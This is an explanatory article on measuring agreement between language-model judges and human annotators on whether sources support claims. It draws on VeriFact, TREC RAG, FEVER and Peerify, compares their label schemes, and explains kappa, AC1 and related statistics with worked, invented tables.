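# How far language-model judges agree with human annotators on whether a source supports a claim

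## Support labels and the comparison of a model judge with people

Language models now write summaries of medical records, answers to search queries and long reports with links to web pages. People used to check whether the source documents supported such a text by reading both, but increasingly a second language model, called a judge, does this. The judge receives a claim (one statement from the text) and a source (the passage, page or record that should support it), and returns a support label such as "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". To find out how far they can trust a judge, researchers ask people, often experts in the subject, to label the same claims, and then count how many of the labels match.

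Many published figures depend on judges of this kind. A "hallucination rate" is usually the share of claims that a judge marked as wrong or unsupported, and a citation score is usually the share marked as backed by the cited page. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the safety document for a new set of ChatGPT models, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% against its predecessor, with a grading model with web access identifying the errors. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) requires inline citations in answers to 950 difficult questions and scores the answers with a pipeline that searches the web for evidence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) also used a model as judge to score the citations of 14 models, with results from 24% to 77%.

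The human check behind such numbers can be small. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, at most about seven per model tested. If they had found 90 of 100 verdicts correct, the margin of error would still have been about six percentage points either way. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) checked its judge more carefully. Two authors independently labelled 150 claims for factual errors, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and labelled smaller samples for two kinds of inconsistency. If a judge is lenient, or lenient with one kind of claim and harsh with another, every rate computed from its labels shifts accordingly.

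Two large studies have published this comparison in detail. For each of 100 patients, *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) took two accounts of the hospital stay, one by a clinician and one by a language model, and split them into claims, 13,290 in total. Three clinicians from a pool of 25 labelled each claim against the patient's notes, and the judge was Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The journal *NEJM AI* published the study in December 2025, and researchers can obtain the labelled claims as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026).

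The other study, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), comes from TREC, a long-running series of text-search evaluations. The track covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages and then writes an answer that cites them. Assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) labelled almost 11,000 pairs, each consisting of an answer sentence and the first passage it cited. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the same pairs. Both model judges date from 2024, and much stronger models have come out since, so the scores will go out of date sooner than the method. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in which GPT-OSS 120B judged alongside the NIST assessors.

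### Support is not truth

Support is a relation between a claim and one particular text. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed that a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". In their example, an encyclopedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release month of his album *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. The statement to check is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph doesn't give his age at the time, but a reader can work it out from the dates, so the paragraph supports the statement. Support therefore covers what follows from a text as well as what it states word for word.

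How much a reader may add to the source is harder to define. Rashkin and colleagues also imagine a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the claim the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical versions. Their formal definition requires only that a "generic hearer" agree "with a chosen level of confidence", and two sensible people could choose different levels. The claim must also make sense on its own, because nobody can check "he was 25 years old" without knowing who he is and which year is meant. GPT-4o applied much the same test in the TREC study, where its instructions suggest putting "according to the citation ..." in front of the statement and checking whether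 the result is accurate.

A support label records whether the source backs a claim, not whether the claim is true. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of model-written summaries, gives the example of a passage that states that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that says "water is odorless" would fail, even though the statement is true, and a summary that repeated the passage's mistake would pass.

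Under the VeriFact prompt, the judge must treat the patient's record as "correct and the source of truth". Real records contain misdiagnoses, misunderstandings and old text pasted into new notes, and Chung and colleagues point out that an error can survive in earlier notes after a later note has corrected it. The judge can therefore label a summary "Supported" when it repeats an error from the record. If a patient is new to the hospital and has almost no record there, the judge will label true statements about that patient "Not Addressed", because there is nothing to check the statements against.

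Rashkin and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether statements are true. On their account, that requires a separate measure of how good the source is. Many later writers use "faithfulness" for agreement with a source and "factuality" for agreement with the world, but the terms are not used consistently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that the distinction depends on what a researcher takes as the "fact". If it is the source text, the two words mean the same thing. *HalluLens* (2025) uses "hallucination" only for inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, so a hallucinated sentence can be true, and a sentence can be false without being a hallucination.

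Confusing support with truth can lead to misreading the headline numbers. Onweller and colleagues call their strictest score "Fact Check" and describe it as factual accuracy, but their judge decides whether the cited page supports the claim. A claim that the page does not mention gets zero, even if it is true and the model linked to the wrong page. GPT-5 Mini's score of 39% therefore does not mean that 61% of its cited statements were false. OpenAI's error rate is closer to a measure of truth, since its grader can search the whole web for factual errors and is not limited to one source fixed in advance, so the two numbers should not be compared.

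People also sometimes judge whether a claim is true rather than whether the source supports it. Thakur and colleagues found sentences that an assessor had marked as fully supported although the passage gave them no support. They suspect that the assessor relied on memory or knowledge of the topic.

### From text to verdict

A claim from VeriFact illustrates the usual pipeline. It comes from a six-sentence, model-written account of a 77-year-old man who came to hospital with a bile duct infection. One sentence reads, "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and intubation means putting a breathing tube into the windpipe.

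In the first step, a language model splits the sentence into two simpler claims, one about the drugs and one about the tube, and includes the stated cause in both. The second claim is "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." The six sentences of the account yield 30 such claims.

The system has already broken the patient's notes into short statements of the same kind and stored them in a database, which it now searches by meaning and wording for evidence about the claim. It finds, among others, a nurse's note that the patient "was intubated for the procedure" and another that staff took the tube out shortly after his return to intensive care. The judge reads the claim together with these statements and returns "Not Supported", with the explanation that the notes show the intubation was for procedures. The man did have a breathing tube, but the summary gave the wrong cause.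 If the first step had produced only the claim "The patient was intubated", the same notes would have supported it.

The judge labels 27 of the 30 claims supported, two not supported and one (that the patient had been vomiting) not addressed. This gives the text a score of 90% supported, the kind of figure reported in a results table.

Each step, including splitting the text into claims, can go wrong before the judge has read anything. From a sentence that listed several tests and several findings, the model in VeriFact extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound cannot show. A plain sentence splitter doesn't create such combinations, but it passes on instructions, questions and fragments that assert nothing, so a support label for them makes little sense.

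Retrieval can also affect the verdict. VeriFact's judge receives only the 5 to 50 statements that a search of the record returns, so a claim can look unaddressed because the search missed the right note. The presentation of the evidence can matter too. One claim in the study's appendix was that taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone had led to a patient's altered mental state. The judge received the same seven statements in three formats. When they were sorted by relevance, it chose "Not Supported", because physicians had attributed the patient's state to infection. When they were sorted by date, in two different time formats, it chose "Supported" both times, based on a nurse's note that he had taken the Ambien. The note does not connect the pill with his mental state, so the "Supported" verdict looks wrong. This is a single case, and over the whole data set Chung and colleagues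 saw no clear advantage for sorting by date over sorting by relevance.

When a text has citations, the search step can be skipped because the citation already names the source. The TREC judge received one whole sentence and one passage, typically of 500 to 1,000 characters, and a sentence without any citation automatically counted as unsupported. Someone still has to decide which claims a citation covers. The software of Onweller and colleagues applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so the judge may receive a sentence with a page that was the source only for a neighbouring sentence. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* expands the source partway through, giving claims that the supplied case material leaves open a second check against 346,691 passages of medical reference text.

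### Putting the two sets of labels side by side

The human annotator gets a claim and the same choice of labels as the judge. A clinician in VeriFact saw a screen with a claim such as "She was started on Aspirin.", three boxes to choose from, and a link to the patient's notes as a searchable file. The screen did not show whether the claim came from a clinician's text or a model's. The clinicians could look through the full set of notes, while the judge had only its retrieved statements, so a disagreement may come from the search rather than from how either one read the evidence. The TREC study avoids this problem because the assessor and judge read the same passage. On 22 of its 36 topics the assessors worked from scratch, but on the other 14 they could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, which should make agreement more likely.

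People labelling the same claim sometimes disagree, so researchers need a rule for choosing the single reference label they score the judge against. Chung and colleagues took the majority label of three clinicians and brought in others when all three differed. The TREC data has one assessor's label per pair, which serves as the reference. Either kind of reference label can be wrong, and when it is, the judge loses score for giving the correct label.

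When each claim has one reference label and one label from the judge, a small cross-table can show the whole comparison. The counts here are invented, for 100 claims and VeriFact's three labels. Roughly, "Not Supported" means that the record conflicts with the claim or supports only part of it, and "Not Addressed" means that the record does not mention the claim.

| Reference label (people) | Judge: Supported | Judge: Not Supported | Judge: Not Addressed | Total |
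|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 74 | 5 | 1 | 80 |
| Not Supported | 3 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Not Addressed | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 78 | 17 | 5 | 100 |

Each claim is counted in exactly one cell. The intubation claim would go in the "Judge: Not Supported" column, in the row for the clinicians' label. The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the matches, and its cells add up to 85 of the 100 claims (74 + 8 + 3). Most of these are in the first cell, so the total gives little information about the rarer labels.

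Each row shows how the judge labelled the claims that people put under one label. Of the eight claims that people labelled "Not Addressed", the judge gave three the same label and labelled four "Not Supported". Each column shows how people labelled the claims that received one verdict from the judge, so a user can see how far to trust that verdict. The judge returned "Not Addressed" five times, and people agreed with it on three of those claims.

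In the totals, people labelled 20 claims as lacking full support and the judge labelled 22, so a hallucination rate computed from the judge's labels would look about right. But the judge missed four of the claims that people had faulted and flagged six that people had accepted. These errors nearly cancel in the rate, but they still matter to a doctor who wants to know which sentence to distrust, and they may not cancel on another text. If the judge again missed a fifth of the faulty claims and flagged 7.5% of the good ones, but in a text where half the claims lacked full support, it would report a rate of about 44% instead of 50%.

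## Choosing the labels and defining the negative ones

Researchers choose the support labels before anyone reads a claim, and two studies that both count "not supported" claims may be counting different things. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WiCE*, had crowd workers check sentences from Wikipedia against the web pages that the sentences cite. In the development part of their data, 33% of the sentences had full support, 55% had partial support and 12% had none. The share of "not supported" sentences is therefore 12% if partial support has a label of its own, and 67% if it doesn't. (Neither figure describes Wikipedia as a whole, because Kamoi and colleagues had first filtered out sentences that a weaker model judged fully supported.)

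### The definitions

The simplest scheme has two labels, supported and not supported. *TRUE* (2022) converts older data sets to this form by treating supported claims as consistent with the source and all others as inconsistent, whether the source refutes them or doesn't settle them. Some two-label schemes define the negative label more narrowly. *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the labels of earlier medical data sets. One of these, COVID-Fact, has only "supported" and "refuted", so it has no label for a claim that the source never mentions.

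*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) uses three labels: Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo. Three of the medical data sets on the list use the same labels, sometimes under other names. Annotators wrote FEVER's 185,445 short claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, then labelled them in a separate step. They were instructed to consider only the sentences they had selected as evidence. A claim was Supported if these sentences gave strong reason to believe it, and Refuted if they gave stronger reason to believe it false. NotEnoughInfo was for claims that no information in Wikipedia could settle. The scheme has no label for partial support but seldom needs one, because each claim had to contain a single piece of information.

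The TREC assessors chose among three labels. Full Support means that the passage backs all of the information in the sentence, Partial Support means that it backs some parts but not others, and No Support means that it is "completely irrelevant" and backs no part of the sentence. A passage that contradicts the sentence is clearly relevant, so it fits the definition of No Support badly, but there is no other label for it. The prompt that Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o leaves out the condition about relevance, so any passage that backs no part of the sentence gets No Support.

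The labelling screen shown to clinicians in VeriFact defined a claim as Supported if the record fully supports it, Not Supported if it "is not supported, partially supported, or contradicted", and Not Addressed if the record does not mention it. The August 2026 release of *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* keeps this wording. The definition of Not Supported is partly circular. In ordinary English, a record also fails to support a claim that it never mentions, so a clinician could defend either negative label for such a claim. Chung and colleagues are clearer in their discussion, where Not Supported covers only contradictions and partial support.

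The VeriFact judge chooses among the same three labels in two steps. It first checks whether the retrieved statements address the claim, and if they don't, the label is Not Addressed. If they do, it checks whether they fully support the claim. Full support is labeled Supported, and anything less is labeled Not Supported. The prompt mentions partial support but not contradiction, and it doesn't define "addressed".

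Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, check statements in peer reviews against the manuscript under review, with four labels:

- Supported: the manuscript contains clear and sufficient evidence for the whole claim.
- Partially Supported: the manuscript backs only a qualified or incomplete version of it.
- Not Supported: the manuscript contradicts the claim, or the content it asserts is "demonstrably absent".
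- Not Determined: the manuscript cannot settle the claim either way, because the claim depends on outside knowledge, is too vague, or concerns something for which the manuscript has no evidence.

The last two definitions both involve absence. The only example for Not Supported is a contradiction, where a reviewer complains that a paper has no ablation study but it does. Readers therefore have to guess when absence becomes demonstrable.

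### How the schemes map onto one another

The table sorts claims by what the source contains. "None" marks cases for which the written definitions have no fitting label.

| What the source contains | Two labels | FEVER | TREC | VeriFact | Peerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the whole claim | Supported | Supported | Full Support | Supported | Supported |
| Evidence for part, nothing on the rest | Not supported | None (NotEnoughInfo is closest) | Partial Support | Not Supported | Partially Supported |
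| Evidence for part, evidence against the rest | Not supported | None (Refuted is closest) | Partial Support | Not Supported | Partially Supported |
| Evidence against the claim, none for any part | Not supported | Refuted | None for assessors; No Support for GPT-4o | Not Supported | Not Supported |
| No mention of the claim | Not supported | NotEnoughInfo | No Support | Not Addressed | Not Determined, or Not Supported if "demonstrably absent" |

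Only the labels in the top row match across the schemes. TREC's No Support includes what VeriFact calls Not Addressed, while VeriFact's Not Supported includes everything TREC calls Partial Support. Anyone can merge the finer labels into two afterwards, but splitting two labels into finer ones means reading the claims again. VeriFact's labels alone don't show which of the Not Supported claims the record contradicts and which it partly supports.

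### Four hard claims

Labeling schemes differ on how to treat a claim that the source only partly supports. The summary of the man with the bile duct infection says he came to hospital with nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain. The VeriFact judge found support for the nausea and the pain but no mention of vomiting. As a single claim, this is Partial Support in TREC, Partially Supported in Peerify, and not supported in VeriFact or a two-label scheme. A strict FEVER annotator would choose NotEnoughInfo, since nothing shows the whole claim to be true or false. FEVER's own guidelines are less strict. For the claim "George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732", they accept as full support a sentence that, as printed, mentions that he was a soldier but not the year he was born.

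Splitting the symptoms claim into three replaces its Not Supported label with two Supported labels and one Not Addressed. Kamoi and colleagues also split their sentences, into three parts on average, and had the workers label the parts. A sentence counted as supported if all its parts were, as not supported if none had even partial support, and as partially supported otherwise. Only 18% of the parts were partially supported, compared with 55% of the sentences. So the need for a "partial" label depends a good deal on the size of the claims, but splitting doesn't remove it, since the intubation claim is only half right even though it is already one of VeriFact's simple claims.

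It also matters whether the source contradicts the unsupported half of a claim or just doesn't mention it. Suppose a reviewer writes that a method outperforms all baselines (the existing methods used for comparison), but the paper shows that it outperforms most of them. Peerify's guidelines give this as an example of Partially Supported. Under FEVER's guidelines, a source can refute a claim through quantification, so "most" would refute "all". *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) separates the two kinds of half-right claim on a scale from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported). The claim about the baselines would score below zero because it has to be false, even though parts of it are true. The claim about the symptoms would score above zero because evidence is missing but no part is likely to be false.

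**Contradicted.** In another FEVER example, the claim is "Schindler's List received no awards", and the source states that the film won seven Academy Awards. The label is Refuted in FEVER and Not Supported in VeriFact, Peerify and a two-label scheme. In the TREC study, the prompt would lead GPT-4o to choose No Support, and the assessors would probably choose it too because no other label fits better. A citation that disproves the sentence then gets the same TREC score as one about an unrelated subject.

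The boundary of contradiction is less obvious than this example suggests. Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" NotEnoughInfo rather than refuted when a sentence calls her a Colombian singer, because people can have two nationalities. Yet their guidelines treat "It also occurs in nature as snow, glaciers ..." as refuting the claim "Water occurs artificially". Water can occur both naturally and artificially, so by the standard of the Shakira example this sentence doesn't refute the claim either.

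The summary also gives the man a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The judge labelled this claim Not Supported. According to the explanation on VeriFact's score sheet, the retrieved notes did not mention cardiomyopathy, "despite a history of extensive cardiac issues". By the written definition, a claim that the record does not mention is Not Addressed. The judge did use that label for the claim about vomiting, which was a similar case. The notes covered the man's other symptoms but not vomiting, just as they covered his other heart conditions but not cardiomyopathy.

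The judge's verdict on the cardiomyopathy claim is probably a mistake under VeriFact's rules. In a worked example in the VeriFact prompt, the record lists allergies to latex and cefazolin (an antibiotic), the claim is that the patient is allergic to penicillin, and the correct answer is Not Addressed. The cardiomyopathy claim looks like the same kind of case. The judge's choice is still partly defensible, because a long cardiac history does in a sense address which heart conditions a patient has, and if it is complete, the missing diagnosis is evidence against the claim. Peerify's wording, "demonstrably absent", allows this reasoning, so there the claim could be Not Determined or Not Supported, depending on how complete one expects the source to be. In FEVER it would be NotEnoughInfo, in TREC No Support, and in a two-label scheme not supported, which would hide the judge's error.

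Another example in the VeriFact prompt labels a claim Supported although the record only implies it. The claim is "Mr. Sanchez has severe cardiac disease," and the record gives only an ejection fraction of 23%. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and in a healthy heart it is more than half. The judge may therefore draw on medical knowledge that the record doesn't contain.

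FEVER's annotators had to use common sense but avoid their own knowledge of the world. To interpret a value in the source, they would need a second page that explains what it means, and without one the label is NotEnoughInfo. TREC's definitions do not mention inference, so an assessor who knows some cardiology might choose Full Support and another assessor No Support. Peerify asks for "clear and sufficient evidence", which a judge can read too strictly. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues examined 150 errors on claims that came straight from the manuscript and so should all have been Supported. In 83 of them, the judge had the right passage but withheld the label because the passage did not repeat some fine detail word for word. Using fewer labels does not solve this problem, because in a two-label scheme the whole verdict depends on how much inference the rules allow.

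### Reasons for more labels or fewer

Two labels are enough when only one decision follows from them. Chung and colleagues suggest that software could use VeriFact's scores to accept a summary or send it back for revision before a clinician sees it. The reason a claim failed may not matter much for that decision. They also note that others can combine the two negative labels if they don't need the distinction. Combining them raises agreement with the clinicians.

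They kept the labels apart because a clinician would act differently on each. A Not Addressed claim is either a hallucination or new information that the clinician wants to add to the record. The doctors who wrote the original summaries had also seen notes from other wards and talked to the patients, and the data set contains none of that, so deleting every unmentioned claim would remove some of what the doctors knew. If a claim contradicts the record, somebody has to find out whether the summary or the record is wrong.

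This is a good reason for having two negative labels, but VeriFact's two only partly achieve that purpose. If half of a claim is right and the other half is new information, the claim is labeled Not Supported, just as a contradiction would be. A clinician who sees only the label would not know that there might be something to add. A separate label for partial support would fix this, at least when the claims are whole sentences. Kamoi and colleagues make a similar point about data sets for textual entailment, the older task of deciding whether one text follows from another. These data sets usually label both partly supported and unsupported claims "neutral", which Kamoi and colleagues consider not very useful to someone building a system to verify facts.

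More labels also give people more to disagree about. Joseph and colleagues asked clinical experts to check each health claim from Reddit against summaries of ten medical trials, using six labels: Supports, Partially Supports, Inconclusive, Partially Refutes, Refutes and No Relevant Abstracts. The last label separates missing evidence from inconclusive evidence, while FEVER's NotEnoughInfo covers both. Agreement stayed low even after several rounds of work on the guidelines. One claim was that pineapple juice helps with sinus problems. If the writer meant that it helps within a few days, the claim is false, but one expert might call that a minor inaccuracy and another a serious falsehood. The experts often accepted each other's explanations but still disagreed about the label. This is weak evidence against fine-grained labels in general, because the final round had only five claims and five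 experts. The experts also rarely used the labels for degrees of support in that round, since 20 of the 25 verdicts were No Relevant Abstracts.

### Ordered and unordered labels

TREC's three labels form a scale. Thakur and colleagues give Full Support a weight of 1, Partial Support 0.5 and No Support 0, and average the weights to score a system. If the assessor chose Full Support, the score for that sentence is off by half a point when the judge chooses Partial Support and by a whole point when it chooses No Support. A measure of agreement can penalize the first error less than the second.

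VeriFact's labels have no such order. A Not Supported claim may be almost right or completely wrong, and the definitions don't establish whether Not Supported or Not Addressed is closer to Supported. Percent agreement, the study's main measure, counts every mismatch as a full error.

Three of Peerify's labels form a scale (Supported, Partially Supported and Not Supported), and a fourth, Not Determined, stands outside it. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues compared human labels for 300 claims with labels from two language models, whose disagreements were settled by a person. The labels matched exactly on 90.3% of the claims, and on 97.0% when counting one-step differences on the scale as matches. Of the 29 mismatches, 20 were a single step apart and only three were between Supported and Not Supported. The other six involved Not Determined and count as errors even when one-step differences are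 allowed, because that label is not on the scale.

Putting the labels in order requires deciding where to place claims that the source doesn't mention. TREC puts them at the bottom. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* puts them at zero, halfway between refuted and supported. Suppose the annotators find no mention of a claim in the source, but the judge finds a contradiction. Under the wording of GPT-4o's prompt in the TREC study, both would choose No Support, so their labels would match. On the Wikipedia scale, their labels would be half the scale apart. In VeriFact, this would be a full mismatch, as serious as if the judge had labelled a contradicted claim Supported.

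## Choosing measures of agreement

After choosing the labels, researchers still have to summarize the cross-table as a single number, and the same table can give 92% or 0.29 depending on the formula. In the invented table below, a human annotator and a judge have each labelled 100 claims, using only two labels to keep the arithmetic short. The letters name the cells.

| | Judge: Supported | Judge: Not supported | Total |
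|---|---|---|---|
| People: Supported | 90 (a) | 4 (b) | 94 |
| People: Not supported | 4 (c) | 2 (d) | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of claims on which the two labels match:

percent agreement = (a + d) / n = (90 + 2) / 100 = 92%

A program that printed "supported" for every claim would match the annotator on 94 claims, two more than the judge did. This constant-judge baseline is the share of claims with the most common reference label, which readers can get from the row totals. If the annotator had called only half the claims supported, the baseline would be 50% and an agreement of 92% would be impressive.

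### Correcting for chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to take such matches into account:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own label frequencies but labeled independently. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products gives Pₑ. Here Pₑ is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. The judge's agreement is 29% of the way from chance to perfect. The constant judge gets a kappa of exactly 0, because its expected and observed agreement are both 94%. A teaching page from the University of York, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, has a similar example, in which two observers agree on 68% of cases although their ratings are independent.

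Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) still applied the scale to 54 model judges that compared answers with reference answers.

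Plain kappa treats all mismatches alike. For labels on a scale, such as TREC's Full, Partial and No Support, weighted kappa gives partial credit when the two labels are close. The formula stays the same, but Pₒ and Pₑ become weighted sums over all cells of the table. With linear weights on three labels, an exact match counts 1, a one-step difference 0.5 and a two-step difference 0. Quadratic weights raise the one-step value to 0.75.

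Suppose people and two judges all choose Full Support for 50 sentences, Partial for 30 and No Support for 20, and each judge matches people on 80 of the 100. One judge's errors are all a single step, half of them between Full and Partial and half between Partial and No Support. The other judge only ever confuses Full with No Support. Both have a plain kappa of 0.68. With linear weights, the judge with the small errors gets 0.76 and the other 0.51, and with quadratic weights they get 0.84 and 0.34. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret if the paper doesn't name its weights. (With only two labels there are no near misses, so the weighted kappa of the first table is still 0.29.)

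Cicchetti and Fleiss concluded from simulations in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa* that weighted kappa is the right statistic for ordered ratings and needs 20 to 100 cases, depending on the length of the scale. Weighted kappa doesn't suit VeriFact, whose labels have no agreed order.

Correlation is a poor measure of agreement even when the labels are ordered, because it ignores a constant difference in strictness between the judge and the human annotators. In an illustration by Han and colleagues, a judge that always scores 0.3 points lower than people on a scale from 0 to 1 has a correlation of 0.95 with them but a kappa of only 0.45.

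### The kappa paradox and AC1

A kappa of 0.29 alongside 92% agreement is an example of the kappa paradox. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) described two such paradoxes, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with small tables. In the better-known paradox, kappa drops when both raters use one label for most cases. In two of the tables, the raters agree on 85 of 100 cases, but kappa is 0.70 when they use both labels about equally often and 0.32 when one rater gives 85 cases the same label and the other gives that label to 90.

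This is because agreement can't exceed chance by much when most claims have the same label. In the invented table of 100 claims, 89 matches are expected by chance, so each additional match raises kappa by about 0.09.

The other paradox is that kappa can go up when the two raters use the labels with different frequencies. At 60% agreement, Shankar and Bangdiwala get a kappa of 0.13 when the raters say yes 60 and 70 times, and 0.26 when they say yes 60 and 30 times. So a judge that is much stricter than the human annotators can have a higher kappa than one that is about as strict as they are, even if both judges match the annotators equally often. Merging labels can also change kappa, because it changes how often each label is used.

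Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa overestimates chance because it treats every rating as a possible guess. Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

Pₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (q − 1)

Here q is the number of labels and πₖ is the share of items given label k, averaged over the two raters. For two labels, the term reduces to 2π(1 − π). In the invented table, this is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91.

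The formula for AC1 comes from a simple model in which a rater either knows the right label or guesses by flipping a coin. Agreement by chance happens only when at least one rater guesses, and the two then match half the time. Guessing can't be observed directly, so Gwet estimates how often it happens from the label frequencies. A more even split suggests more guessing. In simulations of this model with 95% of cases in one category, kappa underestimated the true reliability by 32% to 60%, and AC1 by about 2% at most.

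Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, are not persuaded by the simulations, because Gwet defined the "true" reliability inside the coin-flip model, and a formula derived from that model would be expected to come close to it. They also point out that 2π(1 − π), the term AC1 subtracts, is the probability that two independent raters with the same label frequencies will *disagree*. In the invented table, kappa subtracts 0.887 and AC1 subtracts 0.113, which add up to 1. For a given percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the labels become more lopsided, while kappa falls.

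This can produce odd results. Vach and Gerke describe two raters who each say yes to 90 of 100 cases and never say no to the same one. Their agreement is 80%, the lowest possible with those frequencies, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. In the invented table, if the judge had picked its six "not supported" claims at random, its AC1 would be about 0.87 on average, not far below the actual 0.91. The constant judge has a higher AC1 than either, at 0.94.

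Gwet's own example of the paradox has the same problem. Two raters sort 125 cases, agree that 118 are positive, and split on the other seven, so they never agree on a negative. Kappa is slightly below zero and AC1 is 0.94. People usually run a support check to find the unsupported claims, which correspond to the negatives here, so for that purpose a value near zero is a fairer description than 0.94. Gwet takes it as obvious that these raters are reliable, which is reasonable if the positive cases are what matters.

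*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a measure such as AC1 when one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases, which would include most support data. This suits someone who wants a figure close to raw agreement. But when most claims are labeled "supported", AC1 adds little to percent agreement, and it can hide a judge that never marks a claim as unsupported. The Landis and Koch scale does not apply to AC1, though it is commonly used to interpret it. Vach and Gerke object to this practice because AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot.

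### Figures for a single label

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy for the paradoxes was to report agreement on positive and negative decisions separately. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the same when the condition of interest is rare. Label-specific agreement for a label X is:

agreement on X = 2 × (claims both raters label X) / (claims people label X + claims the judge labels X)

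For "supported" this is 180 / 188, or 96%. For "not supported" it is 4 / 12, or 33%.

When the human labels are the reference, two more figures show which way the judge's errors go. Sensitivity for label X is the share of claims people labelled X that the judge also labelled X. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of claims the judge labelled X that people also labelled X. Label-specific agreement, known in machine learning as the F1 score, is the harmonic mean of the two. In the invented table, all three are 33% for "not supported". They are equal because people and the judge each used that label six times.

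Sensitivity and PPV differ when the judge uses a label more or less often than people do. In the earlier hypothetical table with VeriFact's three labels, sensitivity for "Not Addressed" is 38% (three of eight), PPV is 60% (three of five) and label-specific agreement is 46%. A hospital that wants to catch every invented detail would worry about the low sensitivity, while a doctor tired of false alarms would look at PPV.

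If a judge never uses a label, its sensitivity for that label is zero and its PPV is undefined, since there is nothing to divide by. In VeriFact, Chung and colleagues could not give a PPV for "Not Addressed" on whole sentences from model-written summaries, because the judge never chose that label for them.

The next table compares the original judge with the constant judge and with one slightly better than the original. The better judge finds three of the six unsupported claims instead of two, and wrongly flags three supported claims instead of four. The human labels are the same for all three judges.

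| Measure | Original judge | Always "supported" | Slightly better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0 | 0.47 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Agreement on "supported" | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Agreement on "not supported" | 33% | 0% | 50% |

Percent agreement is the same for the better judge as for the one that gives every claim the same verdict, and AC1 is higher for the constant judge. Kappa and agreement on "not supported" are both higher for the better judge, but both change by a large amount because two claims out of 100 moved from one label to the other.

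### Agreement where at least one rater chose a label

With three annotators, researchers compute agreement for each pair and take the average. Three people form three pairs, so one claim can score only 100%, 33% or 0%. It scores 100% if all three chose the same label. If two agree and one dissents, only one pair matches, which gives 33%. If all three chose different labels, which takes at least three labels, no pair matches. Gwet gives the general formula for r raters, of whom rₖ chose label k:

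agreement on one claim = Σ rₖ(rₖ − 1) / (r(r − 1))

The percent agreement for a data set is the average over its claims, so a low figure can reflect fairly mild disagreement. If two of three annotators agreed on every claim and the third dissented, the figure would be 33%, because only one of the three pairs of annotators would agree.

To find out which labels cause disagreement, Chung and colleagues also averaged agreement over subsets, such as the claims that at least one of the three clinicians had labelled "Not Supported". This average resembles label-specific agreement, but selecting the subset itself lowers it. The subset includes every claim on which the clinicians disagreed about "Not Supported", even if only one of them chose that label by mistake, but excludes the claims that all three called supported.

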